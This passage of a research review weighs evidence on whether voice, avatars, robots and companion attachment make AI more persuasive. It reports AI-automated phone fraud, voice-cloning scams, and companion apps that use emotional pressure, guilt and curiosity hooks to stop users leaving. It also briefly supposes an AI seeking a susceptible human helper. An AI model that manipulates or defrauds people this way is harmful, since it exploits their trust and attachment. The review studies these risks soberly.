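*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-Automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested live conversation, which recordings leave out. In the experiment, 240 people took part in live calls from an AI. Many revealed sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about telephone fraud. This is better evidence of compliance than a survey answer because people did what the caller wanted. The experiment shows that an AI with no face or physical presence can get people to act against their own caution, but it doesn't show whether the same AI would have done worse by typing.

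Some frauds depend on imitating a voice the victim knows. Arshad (2026) reports one such case in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*. A marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion told Arshad that a familiar voice lowers people's defences, and recommended that every family agree on a safe word.

Dreyfus thought that deep trust grows out of being together in person, and the mother in this case presumably came to trust her daughter that way. By cloning the daughter's voice, the criminals could exploit that trust without having built it themselves. The example suggests that a body can be important for creating trust without being necessary for exploiting it. The costly-signal account leads to the same conclusion, because the listener believes that the speaker has a lot to lose by lying.

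A voice can also matter because it lets an AI use the telephone. Heiding and colleagues calculated that telephone fraud loses money if the criminal pays human callers US wages, but appears to be profitable with several of the AI systems. They concluded that the main danger at present is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion. An AI that is only as convincing as an ordinary caller can do a lot of harm if it can make thousands of calls at once.

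### How speech might change the AI's lead

None of the experiments above pitted AI against human persuaders in live speech. Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing voice agents with humans as sparse. The typed contests give some idea of what might happen, and what follows is inferred from their figures.

At 150 words a minute, each of the typing AI's 294-word messages would take about two minutes to say. Over the usual 6.5 exchanges, the AI would talk for almost 13 minutes of a 14-minute conversation, and few people would stay on the line. If the AI and the person shared the time equally, each could say about 1,050 words.

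| Persuader | Words typed per conversation | Words spoken in seven minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AI at full speed | about 1,900 | about 1,050 |
| Coached debaters | about 280 | about 1,050 |

Speech would cut the AI's output nearly in half and end its lead of almost seven to one in words.

The conversations about feminism suggest that the estimate of 1,050 words is slightly too high. People and AI together spoke about 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes, or 126 words a minute including pauses. At that rate, a 14-minute conversation would contain about 1,770 words from both sides, fewer than the typing AI wrote alone. However, Frantzi and colleagues limited the length of each spoken reply, so an AI without that limit might have said more.

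Hackenburg and colleagues found a tie between the coached debaters and the slowed AI, which suggests that a spoken contest would also be close. But the slowed AI adapted by packing its claims more tightly. It made about 12 in 350 words, or one every 29 words, compared with one every 51 words at full speed. If it kept up the tighter rate in speech, it would make about 36 claims in 1,050 words, almost as many as the full-speed AI made in text.

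The coached debaters made only about one claim every 62 words, which would give them about 17 in seven minutes. They might also run out of facts, whereas an AI wouldn't. But 36 claims in seven minutes is one every 12 seconds, and a listener can't go back to the ones they missed.

Reading takes time too. At 240 words a minute, 1,900 words take about eight minutes to read, so people probably skimmed some of what the typing AI wrote. If so, speaking would be less of a disadvantage for the AI than the word counts suggest.

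Speech allows three times as many words as the slowed AI typed, so the loss from saying less than in text should be smaller than the 4.2 points the AI lost when slowed. Video made political messages from people roughly 2 or 3 points more persuasive, and a good AI voice might add a similar amount. The gain and the loss are close enough that the same AI could be slightly more or slightly less persuasive aloud than in text.

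Reading (c) could therefore be true when speech and text use the same words, but false in an ordinary phone call, where the AI has time for fewer words. An AI that talks while showing its evidence on a screen could avoid much of this trade-off, because the listener could hear a voice and also read.

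## Experiments with avatars and robots

The effects of faces and bodies are harder to test than those of voices, because an AI that is given a face is usually given a voice too. People usually answer an avatar aloud, and a robot may also gesture and be in the same room as them. When an avatar or robot is more persuasive than a text chatbot, any of these differences could be the reason.

### Four avatars against a chatbot

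In the most detailed comparison of avatars with text, *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each spoke aloud with a different AI avatar: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. The fifth typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. The conversations lasted at least five minutes and were about packaging and the environment. All five versions of the AI could draw on the same facts, such as the footprint of a refill pouch compared with a plastic bottle.

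Everyone did a simulated shopping task before and after. They chose between two equally priced products, one of which had less packaging, in each of four categories (snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit). The score is the number of low-packaging choices, from 0 to 4. They also answered questions about their environmental attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher each group scored than the group with no conversation, after adjusting for earlier answers and personal characteristics.

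| AI | Low-packaging choices (0 to 4) | Environmental attitudes (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +0.49 | +0.36 |
| Greta Thunberg | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Emma Watson | +0.48 | +0.14 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.40 | +0.06 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 |

All four avatars changed what people chose, and their effects were too similar to tell apart. The fairest comparison is between the avatar of an unnamed woman and the chatbot, because both had an ordinary identity and similar instructions. The avatar led to 0.40 more low-packaging choices per person than the chatbot (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67).

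The unnamed woman's lead on attitudes was only 0.11 points, or 1.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 4.8. The true effect could therefore be zero, but it could also match the 2 or 3 points that video adds to a political message.

Only conversations with the whale clearly changed attitudes compared with having no conversation. The whale talked in the first person about its warming home. An automated classifier found personal testimony in 55 per cent of the whale's passages and 10 per cent of the unnamed woman's. No group had a typed conversation with a whale, so the story may have mattered more than the picture or the voice.

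None of the conversations changed people's willingness to donate to a climate cause or share climate information, or their support for climate policies. But the conversations were about shampoo bottles and didn't argue directly for donating. When Hackenburg and colleagues had a text-based AI make that argument, people gave more.

### Several changes at once

People in the avatar groups saw a picture, heard a voice and answered aloud, while people in the chatbot group did none of these. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn acknowledge that they can't tell which of these made the difference. Facial expression probably didn't, since the system apparently showed still images while the voice spoke. Credibility probably didn't either, because people rated the unnamed woman and the chatbot equally credible on average, at 4.69 out of 7.

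Several of the remaining explanations have little to do with a body. People can skim a typed reply but not a spoken one. Someone who has just said aloud that refills are a good idea may feel bound to choose them, or may guess more easily what the researchers hope to see. The words also differed somewhat. The chatbot encouraged people to reflect on their habits in 84 per cent of its passages, compared with 72 per cent for the unnamed woman.

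A factorial experiment could separate these explanations. For each participant, a computer would randomly and independently choose whether the AI's replies are spoken or written, whether a picture appears, and whether the participant speaks or types, which makes eight groups. With 576 people, each group would have only 72, but researchers could estimate the average effect of the voice by comparing all 288 people who heard one with the 288 who didn't. They could estimate the effects of the picture and of the participant speaking in the same way.

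The comparison is also hard to interpret because the chatbot had no effect on product choice. Text-based AI has moved opinions by more than 10 points in other experiments, so this chatbot was a weak comparison. It kept its messages short, could bring up the refill comparison once, and otherwise gave figures only when asked. The avatars followed the same rules about figures, but those rules probably hurt the chatbot more, since text's main advantage is delivering many facts quickly. Speech and a picture seem to help an AI that says little, but they might add less to one that already makes 37 claims in a conversation.

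The result is also evidence, though only weak, that a face adds a fixed amount to the effect of the words rather than multiplying it. If the chatbot's words had no effect, multiplying that effect could not produce a gain of 0.40 choices. But the chatbot's true effect could have been as high as 0.28.

About two months later, 287 of the 576 participants returned. Only the whale group still made clearly more low-packaging choices than the group with no conversation, by 0.66. For the unnamed woman's group, the difference was 0.26, with a confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.76, so the effect may or may not have lasted. The return rate was similar in every group, which makes it less likely that dropouts biased the comparison, but losing half the sample made smaller effects hard to detect. Some participants had also talked to their assigned AI again in August, so the follow-up can't show how long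 the effect of a single conversation lasts.

### Smaller steps from text to a face

*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to adding one cue at a time. In this experiment, an AI played the user 30 years in the future. The researchers divided 92 people into four groups of 23. One group typed to the future self, one heard it speak in a clone of their own voice, and one heard the cloned voice and saw its face move. The control group talked to a neutral voice that didn't play their future self.

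Compared with the control group, the typed version raised people's sense of connection to their future selves by 0.60 points, the voice by 0.76 and the avatar by 0.74. The differences between the three could easily be due to chance. People also rated the three about equally persuasive, although these ratings don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

A study with groups of 23 can reliably detect only very large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations. That is seven to ten times the advantage of video over a transcript in political messages, so the study could have missed a useful benefit from the avatar.

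Everyone in the typed version's group also saw a portrait of themselves aged by 30 years, which may have had an effect of its own. Albrecht and colleagues cite earlier work in which bank customers who saw aged versions of themselves were 16 per cent more likely to pay into a retirement account. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of what speech and movement add to text with a picture, and it found no clear benefit from either.

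The channel did affect what people talked about. In text, 53 per cent of messages were about careers and business, while the voice and avatar conversations included more reflection on happiness and the meaning of life. Such reflection might help a persuader who needs to learn what someone cares about, even if the channel doesn't change the result of a single conversation.

In a small study of emotional support, people rated an AI slightly higher when it had only a voice than when it also appeared as a virtual human. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had ten people with psychological training pretend to be distressed first-year students and talk to both versions. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust averaged 7.5 for voice alone and 7.05 with the virtual human. Ratings of how well the AI had addressed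 their concerns were 8.15 and 7.2.

Ten participants are too few to establish differences this small, and the voice-only version used different voice software in at least some conversations. The interviews suggest why a face might not help. One participant said that without a face they could imagine someone they trusted, as Walther's hyperpersonal model predicts. Another participant found the virtual human's negative expressions distressing.

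An avatar can be more persuasive when its movements respond to the listener. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee, in which a virtual agent was more persuasive when it mimicked people without their noticing. This supports the enactive idea that coordination between two parties matters. They also cite a virtual-reality experiment in which giving an agent a body made it feel more present but didn't reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks.

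### The uncanny valley

The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like artificial figures more as they become more human-like, until the figures are almost human. At that point, small flaws make them seem eerie and liking falls sharply. It recovers once a figure looks and moves like a real person. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley. If it affects persuasion too, a nearly human avatar should be less persuasive than either a cartoon or a real person.

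In *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz compared a real woman, a nearly photographic AI avatar and a cartoon-like AI avatar as presenters of the same script. In December 2023, they asked 650 Americans to imagine having dental implant surgery and then showed them a video of one of the presenters giving aftercare instructions. Some participants learned beforehand that AI had generated the video. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely they were to follow the instructions and to return to the same dentist.

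| Presenter | Follow the instructions | Return to the dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Real woman | 6.52 | 6.48 |
| Nearly photographic avatar | 6.53 | 6.32 |
| Cartoon-like avatar | 6.27 | 5.97 |
| Nearly photographic avatar, labelled as AI | 6.36 | 6.17 |
| Cartoon-like avatar, labelled as AI | 6.42 | 6.16 |

Without a label, people were as willing to follow instructions from the nearly photographic avatar as from the real woman, although they rated the avatar's appearance lower. They were least willing to follow the cartoon's instructions, which is the opposite of what the uncanny valley predicts.

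The label almost eliminated the difference between the two avatars. Perhaps a cartoon seemed out of place after surgery without a label to explain it. Both labelled avatars made people less willing to return to the dentist than the real woman did, so some people may have held the use of AI against the practice rather than the presenter.

These results come from an easy case for persuasion, since few people object to looking after a dental implant. The real woman averaged 6.5 out of 7, which left little room for any other presenter to score higher. Nobody had surgery, so the ratings measure intentions rather than compliance. The experiment shows that an artificial face can replace a filmed one, but it did not test whether it can replace a person in the room, because every presenter appeared in a recorded video.

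The choice of avatar may matter as much as its realism. In a second experiment, with 256 people, women were slightly more willing to follow instructions from a realistic male avatar than from a female one. The difference was 0.32 points, larger than that between the real woman and the cartoon. But the result was borderline statistically significant, and because the experiment used only one avatar of each sex, the difference could reflect something else about those two faces.

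An avatar with the user's own face is a harder test, because people know their own faces so well. Albrecht and colleagues cite research in which people found such avatars much more uncanny than avatars with strangers' faces. In their experiment, people rated the avatar 5.41 for realism, slightly lower than the voice at 5.55 and the typed version at 5.71, though these differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that an uncanny-valley effect may have weakened the avatar's emotional benefits, but people's connection to their future selves rose about as much with the avatar as with the voice.

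Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn tried to avoid the problem by giving their avatars a softer, more animated look. They didn't measure how eerie people found the avatars, so their results can't show whether this helped. In the experiments that used realistic faces, people sometimes liked the avatar's appearance less, but nobody has shown that this made the avatar less persuasive.

### Robots in the room and on a screen

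Even a perfectly realistic avatar is on a screen. Robots allow a more direct test of bodily presence because researchers can put a robot in the room with one group and show the same robot on video to another.

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments that compared physical robots with robots or animated characters on screens. Robots were generally more persuasive in the room than on a screen, and people also saw them more positively. But people responded no differently to a filmed robot than to an animated character. A physical body therefore seems to add little unless it is in the same place as the listener.

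This is some of the best evidence for reading (c), that the same AI would persuade more with a voice, a face or a body. However, Li tallied the direction of each result rather than calculating an average effect, so the review doesn't show how much presence adds. The experiments are also more than a decade old, and robots then couldn't hold the open-ended conversations that language models can.

The advantage of physical presence is clearest when a robot makes an unusual request. People who moved books with a humanoid robot readily greeted it and cooperated with it, both in person and over live video. But when the robot was in the room, they were more likely to carry out an unusual request, and they kept a greater distance from it. Presence didn't affect ordinary cooperation, perhaps because people were willing to cooperate anyway. This supports reading (d), that a body matters only for some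 outcomes, and resembles the large advantage people have when they ask strangers for favours in person.

Physical presence can also have drawbacks. In one comparison, people remembered less of a conversation with a real robot than with a virtual one, possibly because the real robot's novelty distracted them. Such distraction would hinder a persuader who relies on arguments but help one who doesn't want listeners to examine them.

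People may comply more with a physical robot than with a virtual one, even if it doesn't seem more like a person to them. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 34 studies that compared physical robots with versions on screens or in virtual reality. It found no significant difference in social presence, engagement or how human-like people thought the robots were. It didn't pool results on persuasion, but it cites an earlier analysis in which physical robots did better on objectively measured outcomes and no better on people's own ratings.

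If that pattern is right, social presence theory has the wrong explanation for the robot's advantage. People may comply because a machine standing in front of them is hard to ignore, or because they are slightly wary of it. But Li found that people did see robots in the room more positively. Esterwood and colleagues also had only about a dozen usable results for each measure, mostly from small experiments that varied a great deal, so they could have missed a real difference.

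### Robots driven by language models

Robots can now generate their own arguments, but there is little evidence on whether their bodies make those arguments more persuasive. Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected Pepper, a humanoid robot with arms and a head, to a version of GPT-4 in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*. Twelve people divided money between fictional charities, lessons between school subjects and ingredients between parts of a meal. Each time, Pepper argued for the option that had received the least, and the person could then change the division.

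People followed 22 of Pepper's 36 suggestions (61 per cent), even though it paused for about three seconds before each reply and misheard at least one word in 39 per cent of what they said. They followed nine of 12 suggestions about food, but only six of 12 about charities. Most of the changes they made were small, such as moving 10 of 100 francs, and no real money was at stake. People's general attitudes towards the topics didn't appear to change.

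One participant followed all three of Pepper's suggestions but said in an interview that the robot wasn't persuasive at all, because the interaction felt too robotic. She may have followed them out of politeness, or because each small change seemed reasonable. Either way, her opinion of the robot's persuasiveness would have been a poor predictor of what she did.

The experiment had no version of Pepper without a body, so it can't show what the body added. In *Knowledge is power?*, Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues used the same task online with 113 people, who talked to AI agents about fitness, food and investments. People who thought better of the agent tended to think better of its message, and people who thought better of the message were more likely to move resources the way the agent suggested. These correlations don't show that liking an agent makes it more persuasive, since people may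 think well of an agent because they already agree with it. Researchers could test the effect of a body by randomly assigning people to do this task with a robot or with the same AI on a screen.

*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* reports an experiment in which 100 people solved puzzles. Three groups received personalised advice from a robot, either through its voice alone, on video or in person. Two more groups received random advice or none. Comparing the voice and video groups shows the effect of seeing the robot, and comparing the video and in-person groups shows mainly the effect of sharing a space with it. As the title indicates, the robot's presence helped people learn. This may not apply to persuasion, because people solving puzzles want the tutor's advice, while people who disagree with a persuader may resist it.

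Comparisons between a robot and a voice assistant are less precise. In *How Embodiment Shapes Trust and Engagement*, Biswas and Murray (2026) had 71 people play rock-paper-scissors against both the robot Pepper and Amazon's Alexa. Average trust was 4.18 for Pepper and 3.87 for Alexa, and average engagement was 4.30 for Pepper and 3.65 for Alexa. Pepper's lead was about twice as large for engagement (0.85 standard deviations) as for trust (0.42).

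Neither machine tried to persuade anyone, so the ratings don't show which would have been more persuasive. They also differ in voice and software. If Alexa spoke through an ordinary smart speaker, both machines were in the room, and the experiment compared a body with arms and a face to a plainer object rather than to no physical object at all.

A robot's body also limits how many people it can persuade. Unlike an avatar, it can talk to people in only one place at a time, and someone has to buy it, move it and repair it. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn report a list price of 8 cents a minute for the spoken conversations, not including the cost of the language model. At that price, an average conversation of just under six minutes costs about 46 cents.

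## Emotional attachment to companion chatbots

In most experiments on voices, avatars and robots, people interact with a stranger for only a few minutes, but much human influence depends on longer relationships. A chatbot might gain some of the influence that a person gains by being physically present through months of text conversation. But this would happen only if people become attached to the chatbot and the attachment makes them more likely to believe it or do what it asks. There is good evidence that people become attached, but very little that attachment makes them easier to persuade.

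A companion chatbot is one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support over time. Replika and Character.AI are built for this, and some people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews the research using attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. An attached person stays close to the partner, suffers when they are apart, turns to the partner for comfort, and feels secure enough in the bond to explore and pursue goals. De Freitas finds all four signs among users of companion chatbots, though the evidence for the last is tentative.

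### How many people use companions

In the US, 27 per cent of adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). The center, at Elon University, surveyed 1,000 of these users in May 2026. Of those, 31 per cent consider their chatbot a friend, which would be about 8 per cent of all US adults. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that AI gives them the support they need, and 39 per cent that it understands them better than most people do.

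Of these users, 53 per cent turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 39 per cent have told it things they would not tell another person. Simon argued that the hard part of AI persuasion is getting people's attention. A companion chatbot already has its user's attention, and their conversations may also reveal what the user is afraid of.

Teenagers also use AI companions widely. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72 per cent had tried one and 13 per cent used one every day. A third had chosen an AI over a person for an important or serious conversation.

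These figures include people who asked a single question about a quarrel at work as well as people in a daily romance with a chatbot, so they overstate how many people are attached. In one study that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people they rated, including strangers and colleagues. Fluent conversation evidently doesn't create a strong bond by itself. Replika users may feel closer because of how Replika is designed, or because people who want a strong bond choose it.

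### Grief when a companion changes

In February 2023, Replika's maker removed the app's erotic roleplay feature. De Freitas and three colleagues compared users' Reddit posts from before and after the change. The posts became sadder and contained more language that suggests poor mental health, and users said that the companion's whole personality had gone. When OpenAI later replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, users also complained, but with fewer signs of loss. In both cases, users who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express distress and to want the old version back.

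The timing makes this better evidence than a survey. The companies chose when to make the changes, so a sudden rise in sadness just afterwards was probably a reaction to the changes. But people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are not typical users, and some may simply have been annoyed at losing a feature.

De Freitas and colleagues tried to separate grief from annoyance by asking Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users expected to mourn their companion more than any other app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, though less than a pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing it.

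ChatGPT provides clearer evidence than Replika about attachment without a body, because Replika shows its users an animated figure. That figure could explain some of the stronger grief over Replika, but the two products also differ in purpose, and few people use ChatGPT for romance. Users also mourned their chatbots when the Soulmate companion app shut down in 2023, according to a press report that Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) cite in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

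A companion whose loss causes grief can strongly affect someone's happiness, but it may not be able to change their opinions. In the Replika episode, attached users noticed at once when their companion's personality changed, and they objected. This suggests a limit on how a company could use people's attachment to influence them. Users might also object if a company suddenly made its companions campaign for a candidate.

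### A month of typing or talking

If a voice makes a partner seem more present, people should become more attached to a chatbot that speaks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice.

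Emotional dependence, scored from 1 to 5, meant distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those who heard a voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed. The difference was 0.07 for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one, which is small whether these are scale points or standard deviations. People in the voice groups were also very slightly less lonely.

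This is the opposite of what social presence theory would suggest, and it fits the hyperpersonal model's idea that text can bring people closer. But people spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day with the text version, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice, and those who spent longer tended to be more dependent. If a voice makes people stay longer, and that makes them more dependent, comparing people with equal usage times hides part of the voice's effect. On the other hand, listening is slower than reading, so the extra minutes may not mean more contact.

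The advantage of a voice also shrank with heavier use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less with other people and used the chatbot more compulsively than heavy users of text. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so loneliness or having few plans could have caused the heavy use, rather than the other way round.

Few of these people were very attached at the start. Average dependence after the first week was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale, and 72 per cent had never used a companion chatbot. The engaging voice also came with different instructions about what to say, so its effect isn't due to sound alone. The experiment is evidence against the idea that people need to hear a voice to depend on a chatbot, but it doesn't show how a voice would affect people who are already strongly attached.

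A more visible companion may affect users more strongly than text. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which companions improved users' mental health but could harm their offline relationships. Both effects were stronger for augmented reality, which displays a companion in the user's own surroundings, than for basic text. However, unless users were assigned a format at random, those who used augmented reality may already have been more attached to their companions.

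### A month with a friendlier AI

Kirk and colleagues changed how friendly the AI was and left its channel alone. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a text model that represents what it reads and writes internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a steering vector, a further list of numbers that makes the model's replies friendlier when they add it to those internal lists:

new internal state = old internal state + λ × steering vector

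The number λ sets how much of the vector is added. At λ = 1, the model joked, talked about itself and claimed to have feelings and experiences. Setting λ to −1 subtracted the vector and made the model cold and formal. Over four weeks, 2,026 British adults talked for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday with one of five versions of the model, with λ ranging from −1 to 1.

At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale for the friendly versions (λ above 0) than for the cold ones (λ below 0). People also felt better understood by the friendly versions, by 10 points, and saw them as less like a tool and more like a friend, by 14 points, though the average participant still saw the chatbot as closer to a tool. These figures compare the friendly versions with the cold ones, so some of each gap could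 come from the cold versions putting people off.

Attachment was strongest at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the AI less and were less attached to it, which Kirk and colleagues compare to the uncanny valley. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were friendlier. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.3, not far below the value that produced the most attachment.

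Friendliness lost some of its appeal over the month, but people did not tire of the AI. They found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at parting still rose by about 2 points a week across the whole group, and faster with the friendly versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were actually about to lose the AI. For 23 per cent of participants, sadness at parting rose over the month while enjoyment fell.

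At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues told people that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. 44 per cent did, with no extra pay for the time it took. In a parallel study, people who had talked to the AI only once had about half the odds of saying goodbye, which implies a rate of roughly 28 per cent. So politeness explains much of this behaviour, but probably not all of it. On average, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the friendly versions than to the cold ones, so the goodbyes are weaker evidence for the effect of friendliness than the ratings are.

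A month of typed conversation was enough to create mild attachment in ordinary people who had not sought a companion. Dreyfus could reply that someone can be sad to lose a chatbot without trusting it with their savings, and Kirk and colleagues did not test that kind of trust.

For emotional attachment, whether users believe a chatbot is human may matter more than whether it has a body. Dolan (2026), in *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*, reports an experiment on deep conversations. AI created more emotional closeness than humans did, but only when people thought it was a person, and users of companion apps usually know they are talking to an AI.

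### Do lonely people choose companions?

Surveys of companion chatbot users can't show how the chatbots affect people, because lonely people may be more likely to choose them. A widely reported study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users has this problem. According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), users with small social networks who went online to make virtual friends had a poor sense of well-being. They could well have felt that way before downloading the app.

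Following the same people over time gives better evidence of whether companion chatbots cause distress, but it doesn't rule out other causes. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from a Finnish research institute, describes a study of nearly 2,000 Replika users on Reddit. Researchers looked at their posts from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app, and compared them with posts by people whose earlier posts were similar. The Replika users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. But someone going through a divorce might both download Replika and write sadder posts, and matching people on their earlier posts wouldn't reveal the divorce.

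Randomised experiments avoid this problem, and their results on loneliness are mixed:

- **Companion against a human peer.** UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week experiment with 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen student became less lonely, while a supportive chatbot worked no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal.
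- **Friendly AI against cold AI.** Kirk and colleagues found no difference in loneliness or social connection after a month.
- **Conversations with a chatbot.** Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that chatbot conversations may leave people lonelier.
- **Giving up AI.** Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 ChatGPT users' access to AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Those who went without for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, relative to the others, and met more people in person.

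The student experiment bears on the argument about bodies because the human and chatbot partners both communicated only by text during the two weeks, and the human still did better. But De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly face to face beforehand. A peer on the same campus, unlike a chatbot, might also become a friend.

Zhao and colleagues studied people who used ChatGPT mainly for work, so the loss of a machine friend is unlikely to explain their findings. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have typed into ChatGPT. An AI can therefore make people slightly lonelier just by answering their questions, even if they aren't attached to it.

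Selection is a strong objection to claims that companion chatbots cause loneliness, but a much weaker one to the claim that people become attached to an AI without a body, because Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults and randomly assigned how friendly their AI was. Even if lonely people choose companion apps, anyone who wanted to exploit the apps would still have a lonely audience, though lonely people aren't necessarily easier to persuade.

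### When users try to leave

Companion apps already try to influence their users to keep talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations with six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. In five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31 per cent. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this, so companion apps don't have to behave this way.

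The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye, and the companion gave one of six replies. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| The companion's reply to a goodbye | Average time people stayed | Further messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
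| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaining that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Saying that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer, but apparently not through affection. Curiosity explained the hint's success, and anger explained many of the extra messages in the other groups. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The reply in which the chatbot claimed to exist only for the user appealed most openly to a bond, but it kept people for the shortest time of the five.

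These participants had known the companion for only fifteen minutes, so there was little attachment to exploit. The experiment shows that text can delay someone who has decided to leave, even without a body or an emotional bond. It doesn't show that the delay has any further effect. In about three-quarters of the conversations where people sent at least one more message, they repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

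Attached users might respond differently. De Freitas argues in the later review that a companion that acts hurt appeals to people's urge to care for others as well as their own need for comfort. Someone who feels responsible for a companion would then find it harder to leave, so guilt might have an effect after a year even though it had none after 15 minutes. De Freitas presents this as a prediction and proposes testing it by increasing people's attachment before the companion pretends to be upset.

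### Court cases

The most serious claims about companion chatbots come from court cases. In 2023, an English court sentenced a man to nine years for a plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion, which had encouraged him. He pleaded guilty, but his plea doesn't establish that the chatbot caused his actions, and he was also seriously mentally ill.

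In the United States, a mother sued Character.AI and Google in 2024, alleging that her 14-year-old son's relationship with a Character.AI character contributed to his suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on her claim. Kirk and colleagues cite press coverage of another lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of putting users' engagement before suicide prevention, though that case concerns a general assistant rather than a companion app.

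Nobody can know what would have happened in such a case without the chatbot. With hundreds of millions of users, some people will harm themselves or others while using a companion, whatever it says to them. By contrast, De Freitas cites a study in which 3 per cent of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from taking their own lives, but these reports don't prove cause either.

But the trials can't rule out rare, severe effects either. If a companion could talk one user in 100,000 into something terrible, an experiment with 2,000 people would have only a 2 per cent chance of including such a person. Even then, researchers rightly monitor participants and intervene. These rare users matter because an AI looking for a single helper would need only one of them.

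### From attachment to persuasion

Attachment to a chatbot, time spent using it and belief in what it says are different outcomes. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute treats persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities. Few studies of companion chatbots have measured both.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) studied persuasion but not attachment. They told 407 people about a fictional city that wanted a flood barrier, and about experts who recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. With some people it was warm, adding greetings, praise and emojis. With some it also explained its points by relating them to the person's job, studies or hobbies.

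The neutral assistant, with neither warmth nor personal examples, was the most persuasive. Adding either one alone made the assistant less persuasive, but adding both left it about as persuasive as the neutral version. In every group, most people who had at first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the AI. One conversation about flood barriers with an AI that uses emojis is very different from months of friendship, but the result shows that a friendlier manner doesn't automatically make an AI more convincing.

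| Study | Attachment | Time spent | Beliefs and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Emotional dependence over four weeks | Minutes per day | None reported |
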